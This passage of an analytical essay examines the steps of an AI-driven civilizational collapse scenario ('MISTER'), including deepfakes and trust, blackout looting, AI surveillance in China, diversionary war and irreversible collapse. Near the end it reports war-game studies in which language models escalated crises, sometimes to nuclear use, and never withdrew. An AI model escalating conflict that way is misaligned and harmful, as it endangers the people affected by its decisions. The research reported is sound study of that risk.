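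Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) found some evidence of that wider loss of trust when they showed about 2,000 British participants versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions deceived relatively few people but left many uncertain, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. That distrust is partly sensible caution, since fakes do circulate there, and it is different from distrusting the police, the courts or one's neighbors.

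A case from Gabon comes closer to the scenario. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. At New Year the government released a video of him that looked odd, and some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later a group of soldiers attempted a coup, which failed within hours. They said the address had deepened doubts about his ability to govern. Analysts who later examined the video found no sign of manipulation. Doubt about a real recording may have contributed to the coup attempt, but the Bongo family had ruled since 1967 and many Gabonese believed the president had stolen the 2016 election.

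Trust can also fall a long way for reasons unrelated to fakes. In surveys collected by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to under 30% by 1980, after Vietnam and Watergate. It has mostly been low since. AI might push trust lower or keep it from recovering, but low trust alone does not cause a collapse.

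### New York in 1977 and 2003

New York lost power for about a day in July 1977 and again in August 2003, but people behaved very differently in the two blackouts.

*Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout* (Corwin and Miles, 1978) recorded 1,809 incidents of property damage from looting and vandalism and 1,037 fires, 60 of them major. Police made 2,931 arrests, compared with 647 on a normal day, and other accounts give higher figures. Looting and arson caused almost half of the estimated $350 million cost, so 1977 is a clear case of disorder amplifying the damage from a blackout.

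In 2003, by contrast, New York police made about 250 arrests directly related to the outage, according to The New York Sun's *Sea Change*. Police commissioner Raymond Kelly counted 162 arrests for looting, which he still considered a high number, according to Police Magazine's *When the Lights Went Out*. Detroit had no electricity for two days, but its police chief reported no more crime than usual. Police in Toronto, however, recorded 114 incidents of looting, according to The Independent.

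Timing explains part of the difference. The 1977 blackout began after 9:30 p.m., when shops had closed and their owners had gone home. In 2003, as Slate's *Where Have All the Looters Gone?* (2003) points out, the power failed shortly after 4 p.m., leaving more than four hours of daylight for people to get home and the police to prepare. Cleveland had more than 200 patrol cars out by 8 p.m., over 125 more than on an average night. But darkness cannot be the whole explanation, because the November 1965 blackout reached New York after sunset, and Corwin and Miles describe the looting and arson that night as negligible.

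The condition of the city mattered too. In 1977 New York had recently come close to bankruptcy and cut public services while unemployment rose. According to Slate, the improvement since then, including in poor neighbourhoods, mattered more than the solidarity that followed the September 2001 attacks.

*Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City* (Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues, 1987) provides the most direct evidence about trust. It compared neighbourhoods during the 1977 blackout and found that looting was heavier where residents had a worse opinion of the police and the courts, and lighter where neighbours were close and supported one another. This fits Link 3 well. However, looting was also heavier where unemployment and violent crime were higher, so it is hard to separate the effect of distrust from that of the conditions that produced it. People in the South Bronx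 could also judge the police from experience, so their distrust did not depend on disinformation.

Even in 1977, the looting ended within about a day, and New York did not fall into a cycle of riots. This is evidence that unrest can break out in a strained city during a blackout, but not that it continues once the power is back.

### How people behave in disasters

New York's calm during the 2003 blackout did not surprise disaster researchers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Blackout teaches America lessons in crisis response*. Since the 1950s they have found that people rarely panic in disasters and usually help one another. In 1961 the sociologist Charles Fritz called this a "therapeutic community", in which people put aside quarrels to rescue, feed and comfort one another. The good conduct that Spaniards reported after the Iberian blackout of 2025 fits this pattern.

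Van Brown (2026) argues in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster* that this research pays too little attention to places that were already in trouble. She compares New York in 1977 with New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, two cities that already had severe poverty, high crime and corrupt police. She also points to violence inside homes, which can go unnoticed when the streets are calm. Requests for restraining orders in Santa Cruz rose by 50% after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake.

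Van Brown chose two disasters in which crime had occurred, so her comparison cannot show how often distressed cities stay calm. She acknowledges that New York had some of the same problems in 1965 and 2003 without widespread crime. Her argument explains well why the exceptional outbreaks of crime happen where they do, but it is less useful for predicting them.

The older research also suggests how disinformation could matter. Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes argued that disasters bring people together partly because the threat comes from outside the community and everyone can identify it. A rumour that blames some members of the community could undermine both conditions. In July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online within hours. Rioters in more than 20 towns and cities attacked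 mosques, police and hotels that housed asylum seekers. The riots continued for several days after a judge allowed the press to name the suspect, who was born in Cardiff. They ended after police made hundreds of arrests, courts began handing down prison sentences and large crowds turned out to oppose the rioters.

Southport is stronger evidence for Link 3 than any election, since a falsehood turned grief into violence in a country with working institutions, though those institutions ended the violence in about a week. If a whole continent lost power, courts and police would work much less well, but so would the phones and internet connections that carry rumours. People's existing beliefs would then matter more than any propaganda sent during the blackout.

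Officials' false beliefs can do as much harm as the public's. After Hurricane Katrina, news organizations and city leaders repeated stories of mass murder and rape among evacuees, most of which turned out to be untrue or unsupported. While people were still trapped by the flood, the mayor ordered some 1,500 police officers to stop search and rescue and deal with looters instead. The belief that society was breaking down slowed the rescue, regardless of how much crime there was.

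Puerto Rico's experience after Hurricane Maria shows that months without electricity need not destroy public order. The storm destroyed the island's grid in September 2017, and engineers took about 11 months to reconnect almost everyone. Researchers at George Washington University estimated nearly 3,000 excess deaths in the first six months, but the island did not descend into lasting riots. Mass protests came almost two years after the storm, when journalists published genuine private messages in which the governor and his aides mocked opponents and joked about the dead. The governor announced his resignation within two weeks, and the largely peaceful protests subsided. However, Puerto Rico could draw on help from the mainland United States, while the blacked-out continents in Kasirzadeh's scenario would have no such help.

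### Unrest after economic crises

Economic hardship has led to unrest more consistently than blackouts have. *Austerity and Anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) compares government budgets with riots, demonstrations, strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in Europe from 1919 to 2008. Instability rose when governments cut spending, and the economic downturns that often accompany cuts did not explain the link. Unrest after cuts was less likely in countries with stronger limits on executive power. An earlier version of the paper reported that the effect was no larger where more people had access to mass media. This is some evidence against the idea that better channels for spreading grievances make unrest worse, although the data predate today's AI.

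*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. After financial crises, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, parliaments became more divided, and street protests became more frequent. Neither ordinary recessions nor other kinds of severe economic shock had these effects. In MISTER, a recession that people blame on a foreign cyberattack might therefore have milder political effects than one they blame on bankers and the politicians who rescued them. Disinformation could then affect how much unrest follows by changing whom people blame.

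Using data on 133 countries from 2001 to 2018, Tahsin Saadi Sedik and Rui Xu of the International Monetary Fund (2020) found that epidemics led to more unrest by reducing output and increasing inequality. Unrest was in turn associated with lower output and greater inequality. A reinforcing loop like this would connect Links 2 and 3, and it does not depend on AI or manipulation. These countries went through epidemics and unrest without civilizational collapse, so either the loop was weak or balancing responses were stronger.

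The unrest in these studies also develops over months and years, while MISTER places it soon after the blackout. An economic crisis might therefore lead to more serious unrest after the emergency, when solidarity has faded and governments decide who should pay for the repairs.

### Distrust and emergency instructions

Low trust may do more damage through quiet disobedience than through riots. During an emergency, governments need millions of people to do inconvenient things, such as staying at home, boiling water or accepting that another district will get power first, and people who distrust the authorities may not comply.

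The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), an international research group, compared COVID-19 infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021. Countries where people had more trust in their government and in one another had fewer infections, while countries with better official scores for pandemic preparedness did not. If these relationships were causal, raising trust in government in every country at least to Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40%.

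Countries with high trust differ from others in many ways that are hard to measure, which makes it difficult to tell whether trust itself reduced infections. Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov (2020) reduced this problem by comparing regions within Europe. When governments imposed lockdowns, people in regions with high political trust cut their non-essential movement more than people in low-trust regions. This supports the idea that trust reduced infections partly by making people more willing to follow the rules.

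The larger figure for trust in other people makes Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, in which synthetic messages imitate friends and relatives, more worrying. If cooperation depends more on whether people expect their neighbours to do their part than on what they think of the government, damage to private trust would be more dangerous than damage to political trust.

Recovering from a blackout also requires cooperation. When power returns to a district after a long outage, refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners start up together and can draw much more electricity than usual. This surge could bring down a fragile, half-restored grid, so operators ask people to switch appliances off beforehand. They can disconnect a district that draws too much, but this delays the restart. Hoarding fuel would also slow the recovery, because backup generators and repair crews need it.

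However, people sometimes comply with requests from authorities they distrust. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japan's government asked households and firms around Tokyo to use 15% less electricity at peak times that summer, though only large users were legally required to do so. Peak demand fell by about 18% from the previous year, even though many Japanese people had lost confidence in the power company and its regulators. They could see the reason for the request, and they saw their neighbours saving electricity too.

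AI manipulation is also better suited to disrupting emergency instructions than to causing lasting hostility. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded within months, but a false evacuation order can work if people believe it for only an hour. Somebody can cheaply imitate a familiar voice giving instructions, as the New Hampshire call showed. Because of the liar's dividend, people who have heard many fakes may also ignore a real order to boil their water. In areas where phones still worked, a few false messages could slow the recovery, which would give people another reason to distrust the authorities. Officials could weaken this loop by using channels that are harder to fake, such as local radio, loudspeaker vans and people whom residents know.

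## What surveillance and weakened rights do in the scenario

In MISTER, Kasirzadeh attributes distrust to surveillance as well as manipulation, but none of her six links begins with surveillance. She lists rights infringements among the harms that converge in the crisis, but does not mention any effects they have. If surveillance and weakened rights contribute to the collapse, they probably do so beforehand, by making societies more fragile.

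### A loop of watching and resisting

Her one-sentence explanation is a reinforcing loop. Governments use AI to watch citizens and predict their behaviour, citizens resist, governments respond with closer surveillance and control, and democratic institutions eventually weaken. She cites earlier writers for the idea but gives no measurements. The loop reinforces itself only if surveillance and resistance each increase the other.

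Hong Kong went through something similar in 2019 and 2020. Mass protests began over a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, not over surveillance. In August 2019 demonstrators sawed down new "smart" lampposts because they feared the cameras could recognize faces, which the government denied. In October the government used emergency powers to ban masks at public gatherings, and masked crowds marched in protest. Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020, and the authorities then arrested most leading opposition figures. The press and the legislature lost much of their independence. This fits the loop, including the damage to institutions, but the state suppressed the resistance and the city did not fall into lasting disorder.

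Research suggests that, in this loop, dissent leads to repression more reliably than repression leads to more dissent. In a 2007 review, the political scientist Christian Davenport noted that governments almost always respond to challenges with repression, whereas repression sometimes reduces dissent, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no effect.

### How people behave when they feel watched

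The scenario itself gives a reason to doubt that surveillance produces resistance. Its citizens censor themselves, and people who keep quiet are not resisting.

As evidence of self-censorship, Kasirzadeh cites *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023). She describes the self-censorship it reports as "correlating directly" with the introduction of AI surveillance, but the researchers did not measure any such correlation. They interviewed 44 opposition politicians, journalists and activists, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, who had been under government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The interviewees described a mixture of informers, physical surveillance and digital monitoring, and the researchers did not think the effects of one technique could be separated from the rest.

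The interviews are better evidence of what fear of surveillance does to political life. Interviewees chose their words carefully or avoided some subjects altogether. One Ugandan, whose television hosts had asked him to tone down his criticism, said he now had to "talk in parables". A Zimbabwean with a large following said about a third of their tweets contained information from people who were afraid to post it themselves. People avoided acquaintances they thought the state was watching. Above all, activists stopped trusting one another, because any colleague might be an informer. Some stopped organizing large demonstrations and held small ones among friends instead.

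People in these two countries have reason to be afraid, as interviewees spoke of torture and forced disappearances. Murray and colleagues argue that similar but milder effects occur elsewhere. They cite research on British protests against fracking, where police filming deterred local sympathizers from taking part and some landowners withdrew their support after the police contacted them.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, measured how people who faced no such threats responded to news of surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. Reading them was legal, but readers might worry that it looked suspicious.

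Views fell by about 30% immediately after the revelations. The fall was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which distorted the data because its readership soared during the Gaza conflicts of 2012 and 2014. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% at the same time, so fear of surveillance could explain about 10 percentage points of the drop. Even that may be too much, because the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 could have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, which would exaggerate the drop.

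It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. Without the Hamas article, views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. With the article included, the trend did not change significantly. Penney also reports that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms, while Sören Preibusch found that changes in people's online behaviour faded quickly. These effects are much milder than those in Uganda and Zimbabwe, which suggests self-censorship depends more on what people think the state will do to them than on how much it can see.

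### Does AI surveillance suppress protest?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested both halves of the loop in China, using records of local unrest and police contracts for facial-recognition AI. Where unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police were mostly reacting to unrest, not anticipating it. This supports the claim that resistance leads to more surveillance.

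The effect of surveillance on unrest is harder to measure because police buy more AI in places with more unrest, so a simple comparison might make AI look like a cause of it. To avoid this problem, the researchers used weather conditions that make local protests more likely, especially on days when people elsewhere in China are protesting. They compared how strongly unrest responded to these conditions in places with more and less police AI.

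A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the response by about a quarter. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the response fell by about half, but cameras alone had no effect. AI bought by other government departments also had no effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run local governments having less unrest and buying more technology.

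In China, unrest led to more surveillance, and surveillance led to less unrest. This is a balancing loop, because one of its two connections is negative. But surveillance need not fall when unrest does, since the police keep the equipment, so each outbreak can leave them better able to prevent the next.

This finding has limits. Weather probably matters most to people who are undecided about protesting, and surveillance may deter them more easily than people who have lost their income and electricity. The unrest data come from news reports, which China censors, although the results were similar for protests, public demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

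Elsewhere, harsh responses to protest have backfired. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked most large social media platforms. Young people already angry about corruption marched, and police killed 19 of them on the first day. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister resigned. Later that month protests over power and water cuts broke out in Madagascar. Security forces killed demonstrators, and the protesters began demanding the president's resignation. In October an army unit sided with them and the military took power. Neither government had surveillance comparable to China's, so these cases are better evidence about crude repression than about AI.

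Uganda's government has increased its surveillance of its opponents. A report by the organization Unwanted Witness said that spyware had probably compromised activists' messaging apps and disrupted their organizing (GhanaWeb, August 2025). Suspicion of surveillance alone can also disrupt organizing. One Ugandan told Murray and colleagues that people could not organize by phone because they assumed the state was listening.

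### Could a closely watched population still riot?

In the MISTER scenario, Link 3 requires widespread protests and riots, but by 2040 people are afraid to speak and the police can identify almost anyone in a crowd. If surveillance works as it seems to in China, it should make Link 3 less likely.

Surveillance could make a society more fragile because most street cameras have no backup generators and would fail in a blackout. People who had behaved because they expected the police to identify them would know the cameras were off. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers after buying AI and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs. In a blackout a city needs officers on the street, like the extra patrols Cleveland sent out in 2003. A state that had replaced patrols with cameras could then lack both. Kasirzadeh does not mention this risk. It would matter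 less where a government could quickly send in soldiers, who can enforce a curfew without cameras.

Surveillance may also hide anger without reducing it. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that people under repressive governments conceal their opinions, so nobody knows how many others share them, and a small event can suddenly reveal widespread opposition. His main example was Eastern Europe in 1989. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers in a country of 16 million, yet the government lost control within weeks that autumn.

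Something similar happened on a smaller scale in China. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in a locked-down part of Urumqi, crowds in several heavily monitored cities protested against Covid restrictions, many holding blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of the restrictions in December, and the police tracked down some of the protesters.

Governments that can watch people closely may also do less to keep them content. Xu Xu (2021) found that after Chinese counties acquired a digital surveillance system, local governments arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods. Grievances could therefore grow while visible protest declined.

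However, surveillance gives rulers information as well as hiding it from them. The Stasi knew about the growing discontent in 1989 and reported it, but the leadership did not respond in time. Neither that uprising nor the protests in China led to lasting disorder. Kuran's theory explains why unrest could surprise everyone in a closely watched country, but Link 3 also requires the riots to continue and obstruct recovery.

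Surveillance might also prevent organized protest better than it prevents rioting. The activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe needed people they trusted to help plan a demonstration, whereas looters need no plan. If surveillance destroyed the groups that could lead a peaceful march and negotiate with officials, the remaining unrest might be more violent and harder to end. Informers could also weaken ties between neighbours, and in New York in 1977 looting was lighter where those ties were strong. This is conjecture, but it would explain how a frightened population could still riot.

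### Are weakened rights a cause, a result or a lost safeguard?

The loss of privacy in MISTER results from surveillance and overlaps with it too much to count as a separate cause, but discrimination can create grievances of its own. From about 2013 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Treatment like this could make people less willing to follow official instructions in an emergency and angrier when services fail.

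The Dutch scandal also shows how rights can work as a safeguard. Parents and their lawyers went to court, journalists and members of parliament investigated, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Similar checks have partly corrected US surveillance. After Snowden's leaks reached the press, a US appeals court ruled in 2015 that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records was unlawful, and Congress ended that programme within weeks. But Congress has renewed the law behind PRISM, the programme Kasirzadeh names as an early warning.

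Amartya Sen made the most famous argument for this safeguard. He observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because newspapers report hunger early and governments that ignore it risk losing elections. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests and nobody could publicly contradict them, so the leadership believed it had far more grain than it did.

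On this view, weakened rights need not start any of the six links. They make other harms last longer, because fewer people can report a mistake or remove those responsible for it. Kasirzadeh writes that a society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as harms accumulate, but she does not explain why. A plausible reason is the loss of courts, journalists and elections able to challenge a government. Representing this loss is the most useful role for the R in MISTER. Bales's general mechanism, in which some harms reduce the capacity to respond to all the others, would then apply to weakened rights as well.

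The safeguard works better against sudden, visible disasters than against slow ones. Sen himself pointed out that democratic India prevented famines but tolerated widespread chronic hunger. Courts have a similar weakness when they judge surveillance. Murray and colleagues criticize judges for often accepting security agencies' claims about how useful a measure is, and for weighing it against one right at a time. A court could therefore approve many measures one by one without considering their combined effect on public life, the kind of accumulation that worries Kasirzadeh.

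### Entrenched rule instead of collapse

A state can lose these safeguards and survive, even after making enormous errors. China's Communist Party stayed in power through the famine, and many authoritarian governments have lasted for decades without independent courts or free elections.

AI could make such control last longer. Beraja and colleagues found a second loop in China, between the state and the AI industry. Firms that won a police contract in a place with recent unrest were producing 48.6% more software within two years, including products for ordinary commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police demand improves the technology, which strengthens the government and can be sold to others. They call the possible result an "AI-tocracy", in which an autocratic government and a successful AI industry sustain each other.

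This loop leads towards the concentrated power that Bales describes rather than MISTER's ending. If such rule became permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe, like the world regime Greaves imagines. However, it would not fit Kasirzadeh's definition of the accumulative hypothesis, because no trigger would cause a collapse.

A cyberattack like the one in Link 1 could strengthen the state. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect the phone records that became a scandal in 2013. After an attack on the grid, governments would have a strong argument for watching people more closely, and many frightened citizens would agree. A blackout of a few days would probably leave governments with more power than before. Surveillance would help bring about a collapse only if the outage lasted long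 enough for the state to lose control permanently.

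## From global disorder to war and irreversible collapse

A government that keeps control during the blackout could still go to war afterwards. In Link 5 of MISTER, governments fail to organize a joint response and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In Link 6, the damage becomes irreversible. These two links turn a disaster into an existential catastrophe, but Kasirzadeh gives them only a few sentences and cites no evidence for either.

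### Do troubles at home lead to wars abroad?

According to the diversionary hypothesis, leaders who are losing support at home start conflicts abroad to win it back. A foreign enemy may unite the public behind the government or give it someone to blame for its failures. Leaders with little left to lose may also gamble on an unlikely victory. The usual example is Argentina, whose military government seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 during an economic crisis.

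Researchers who have tested the hypothesis disagree. Nicholls and Huth, in *When Is Domestic Political Unrest Related to International Conflict?*, studied Japan from 1890 to 1941 and found that unrest led to more aggressive foreign policy when it threatened leaders' support among groups they depended on. Zeigler and colleagues (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, examined 48 democracies with term limits and found that recessions made leaders more likely to initiate a conflict, but only if they could still run for re-election. That fits the hypothesis, but leaders in their final terms initiated more conflicts overall.

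By contrast, Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, re-examined two cases that the diversionary hypothesis should easily explain, the Falklands and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus. He concluded that ordinary bargaining between rival states explained both better. Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, surveyed people in China about the coronavirus and the slowing economy, and found no sign that these troubles changed respondents' foreign policy preferences.

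Zhang (2024), in *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis*, suggests that the results are mixed because leaders facing mild unrest don't need a foreign conflict and leaders facing revolution can't risk one. Conflict should therefore be most likely when unrest is moderate. He tested this on countries with open disputes over territory, sea areas or rivers between 1962 and 2001, mostly in the Americas and Western Europe. For each year he counted events such as riots, strikes, purges and assassinations, and checked whether the country threatened or used force over its claim the following year.

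Countries did so in about 6% of the 5,766 cases. The estimated probability rose by about half as the number of events went from 0 to 30, enough to raise a 6% probability to 9%, and fell again once there were more than about 40. Zhang reports an 80% fall between 30 and 80 events, but his published coefficients imply a fall of about half at most. The statistical support is also weak, since his main estimate is 1.65 times its standard error, which passes the lenient one-sided test he used but would fail the usual two-sided test.

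If Zhang is right, his results count against Link 5. Protests and riots, the kind of unrest in MISTER, had no detectable effect on disputes, nor did guerrilla war or revolution. Only trouble within the ruling elite made disputes more likely. The disputes he measured were threats and uses of force short of war, most of which never become wars. But his data cannot show what happens when a country and all its neighbours are in turmoil at once.

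The evidence from economic crises is similarly mixed. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power and strengthened militarists in Japan, but the Second World War began in Europe ten years after the 1929 crash. Daniel Drezner argued in 2014 that the 2008 financial crisis had not made violence between states more common. If depression leads to war by bringing aggressive governments to power, the wars in Link 5 would start years after the blackout, when engineers could have restored electricity in most places.

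### Why would states in a blackout fight?

A government without electricity has strong reasons to focus on domestic problems. It needs its soldiers at home to distribute food and enforce curfews. Armies have generators, but a long campaign also needs refineries, railways and ports, which depend on civilian power. Leaders may also lose confidence that they could win. Barry Posen argued in 2020 that pandemics make war less likely because wars tend to start when both sides are optimistic about winning.

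The Covid pandemic gave both kinds of evidence. By April 2020 about 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical supplies or other goods, according to the World Trade Organization. Governments failed to coordinate, as in Link 5, but they responded by hoarding rather than invading. Yet Azerbaijan went to war with Armenia that September, before any vaccine was widely available, so a crisis at home doesn't always stop a government that is ready to fight.

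Kasirzadeh names desperation and opportunism as the motives for war in her scenario, and both have precedents. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil. The Japanese navy expected its reserves to last two years at most, and Japan attacked within months, partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. A country with limited fuel after a blackout might likewise prefer to fight before it ran out. The best precedents for opportunism are attacks on neighbours weakened by revolution. Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977, and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, after Iran's new rulers had purged its army. Both attackers misjudged their victims and failed to win.

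A country seeking to exploit the blackout would need electricity of its own, so the most likely attackers are countries that the blackout missed. Invading a blacked-out country with nuclear weapons would still be extremely dangerous, because the nuclear forces of the major powers do not run on the public grid and missile submarines at sea would be unaffected. Smaller countries that rely on a distant ally's protection would be more exposed, since the ally might be unable to send help.

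Kasirzadeh doesn't discuss retaliation, which could lead from the blackout to war without an economic crash or riots in between. Link 1 is an attack, and the victims would want to know who was responsible. The United States began bombing Afghanistan less than four weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its commitment to collective defence.

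The victims might also blame the wrong country. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues that pointed to North Korea, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. If autonomous botnets launched the attack in this scenario, as MISTER's background suggests, there might be no government to blame, but frightened leaders might not believe that.

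Some evidence points to restraint after cyberattacks. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found in survey experiments that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 did not lead to wider war either, but those outages lasted only hours. Restraint would be much harder after a blackout that killed thousands of people.

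### What military AI adds

Military AI could make each of these routes to war more dangerous by leaving less time to think. Sienicki and Sienicki cite work by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (2020) on how AI might upset the balance between nuclear powers through misperception, competitive pressure and faster decisions. AI can also help people check warnings, so the effect depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to verify information or to act sooner.

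A false alarm in 1983 shows why verification matters. On 26 September, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. In a multi-continent blackout, officers would have fewer independent sources to check, and an attack on the grid could look like the start of a larger one. AI trained on peacetime data might also be least reliable in these conditions.

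Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play countries in a war game and found that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a test in which three newer models played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side give way. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw; at most, a model reduced the level of violence.

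Nobody dies in these games, and a model may treat escalation as a move in a story. The researchers also chose the available actions. In a comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), models and national security experts broadly agreed about a fictional crisis between the United States and China but differed significantly in particular actions and strategies. The games' results would matter directly only if governments let models make such decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not prevent a leader from relying on AI advice.

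### Past collapses and the interconnection reply

Even a terrible war would not by itself make the collapse irreversible. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without human extinction or unrecoverable loss. She replies that modern civilization is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region or sector can quickly affect the whole world. She gives the example of Covid-19, which began as a health crisis in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life everywhere.

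Her reply explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would last. Covid is a poor example of lasting damage, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level the following year. Connections between countries also helped the recovery, as when a German company and an American one developed and produced a vaccine together within a year.

A better argument is that people have often recovered from past collapses with outside help, which would not exist if the whole world collapsed together. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries and regained it by adapting the Phoenicians' alphabet. When Roman rule in Britain ended, potters there stopped using the wheel for more than two centuries, but people on the Continent never lost the technique. The Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the 15th century,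 but humanity lost little because other societies carried on.

The argument is weaker than it looks. People developed farming and writing independently in several parts of the world, so societies can sometimes recover without outside help. The attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario also blacks out only three continents, leaving the others with working power stations. Those continents would suffer badly from lost trade, but they would still have their engineers and universities. For the collapse to be global, something else would have to destroy their societies too.

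Roman's *Theories and Models* cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. By that standard, an empire that breaks up into villages has collapsed even if the villagers eat better than before. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of a book by Luke Kemp, says that life for ordinary people did not always get worse when empires fell, and that historians have relied on the accounts of the rich, who lost most. But regions that specialized in one crop and traded for everything else suffered badly when long-distance trade ended. Most of the modern world is specialized in this way, so a collapse today would probably be much harder on ordinary people than many earlier ones.

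### What would make a collapse permanent?

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an argument for irreversible collapse has to show that a hazard has serious real-world effects, that the effects spread, that people fail to stop them, that civilization suffers a catastrophe, and that survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step requires its own evidence, since evidence for one does not establish the next.

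In MISTER, Links 1 to 4 describe how the harm spreads. Link 5, in which governments can't work together, partly explains why people fail to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to bring them to where they are needed. To explain the last step, Kasirzadeh says only that many essential systems have failed together. That would make repairs slow and expensive, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible.

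Sienicki and Sienicki express the difference as a formula, in which the existential risk from civilization-scale catastrophes is p × (1 − Q). Here p is the probability of such a catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity still avoids every permanent loss if one happens. As an illustration, if Q were 99%, lowering it to 98% would double the risk, as would doubling p. Link 6 is a claim about Q, but almost all the evidence for MISTER concerns p.

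They also warn that failing to recover by a particular date does not make a collapse permanent. People might live with reduced capacities for centuries and still rebuild, and they would not have to recreate today's institutions or technology as long as they regained enough capacity for a viable future. To show that a collapse was irreversible, someone would have to explain why no realistic path to recovery remained. There are four main candidate explanations.

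*Lost skills.* Many industrial skills depend on experienced people as well as written instructions. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a classified warhead material, in the 2000s, it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left. It took years to make the material again. The problem could be worse in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, where AI systems maintain themselves and fewer people learn how the machines work. But the United States did recover the skill, and most useful knowledge is far less secret than Fogbank. Libraries all over the world hold books on metalworking, medicine and electricity.

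*Depleted resources.* The Industrial Revolution began with easily reached coal and ores, and miners have since used up much of the best of them. Survivors who had lost modern machinery might be unable to extract what is left. However, the ruins of cities would contain enormous amounts of refined metal. Copper ore often contains less than 1% copper, whereas the wire in old cables is nearly pure. Some coal also remains near the surface in open mines, and charcoal can replace coal in ironmaking, as it still does for some of Brazil's iron. Scarce fuel could slow a second industrialization, but it's less clear that it would prevent one.

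Recovery could be difficult if essential systems need one another to start. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, and by 2040 factories might depend on AI that runs on advanced chips, which only a few other AI-run factories could make. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related problem, in which an organization has the legal right and physical access to switch off an AI system but cannot do without it. They recommend independent backups, human expertise and practice in switching over. Survivors could also return to older technology, since people ran power grids long before computers, but older methods might not feed everyone. About half of the world's population depends on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, so losing the factories that make it could cause famine on an unprecedented scale. A smaller population could still rebuild.

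*Nuclear war* is the most serious candidate because it would kill people and destroy infrastructure in many places at once, directly connecting Link 5 to Link 6. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that after a war between the United States and Russia, soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a famine that killed more than five billion people. Researchers disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated a much smaller climate effect for a regional war. Even if Xia and colleagues are right, billions of people would survive.

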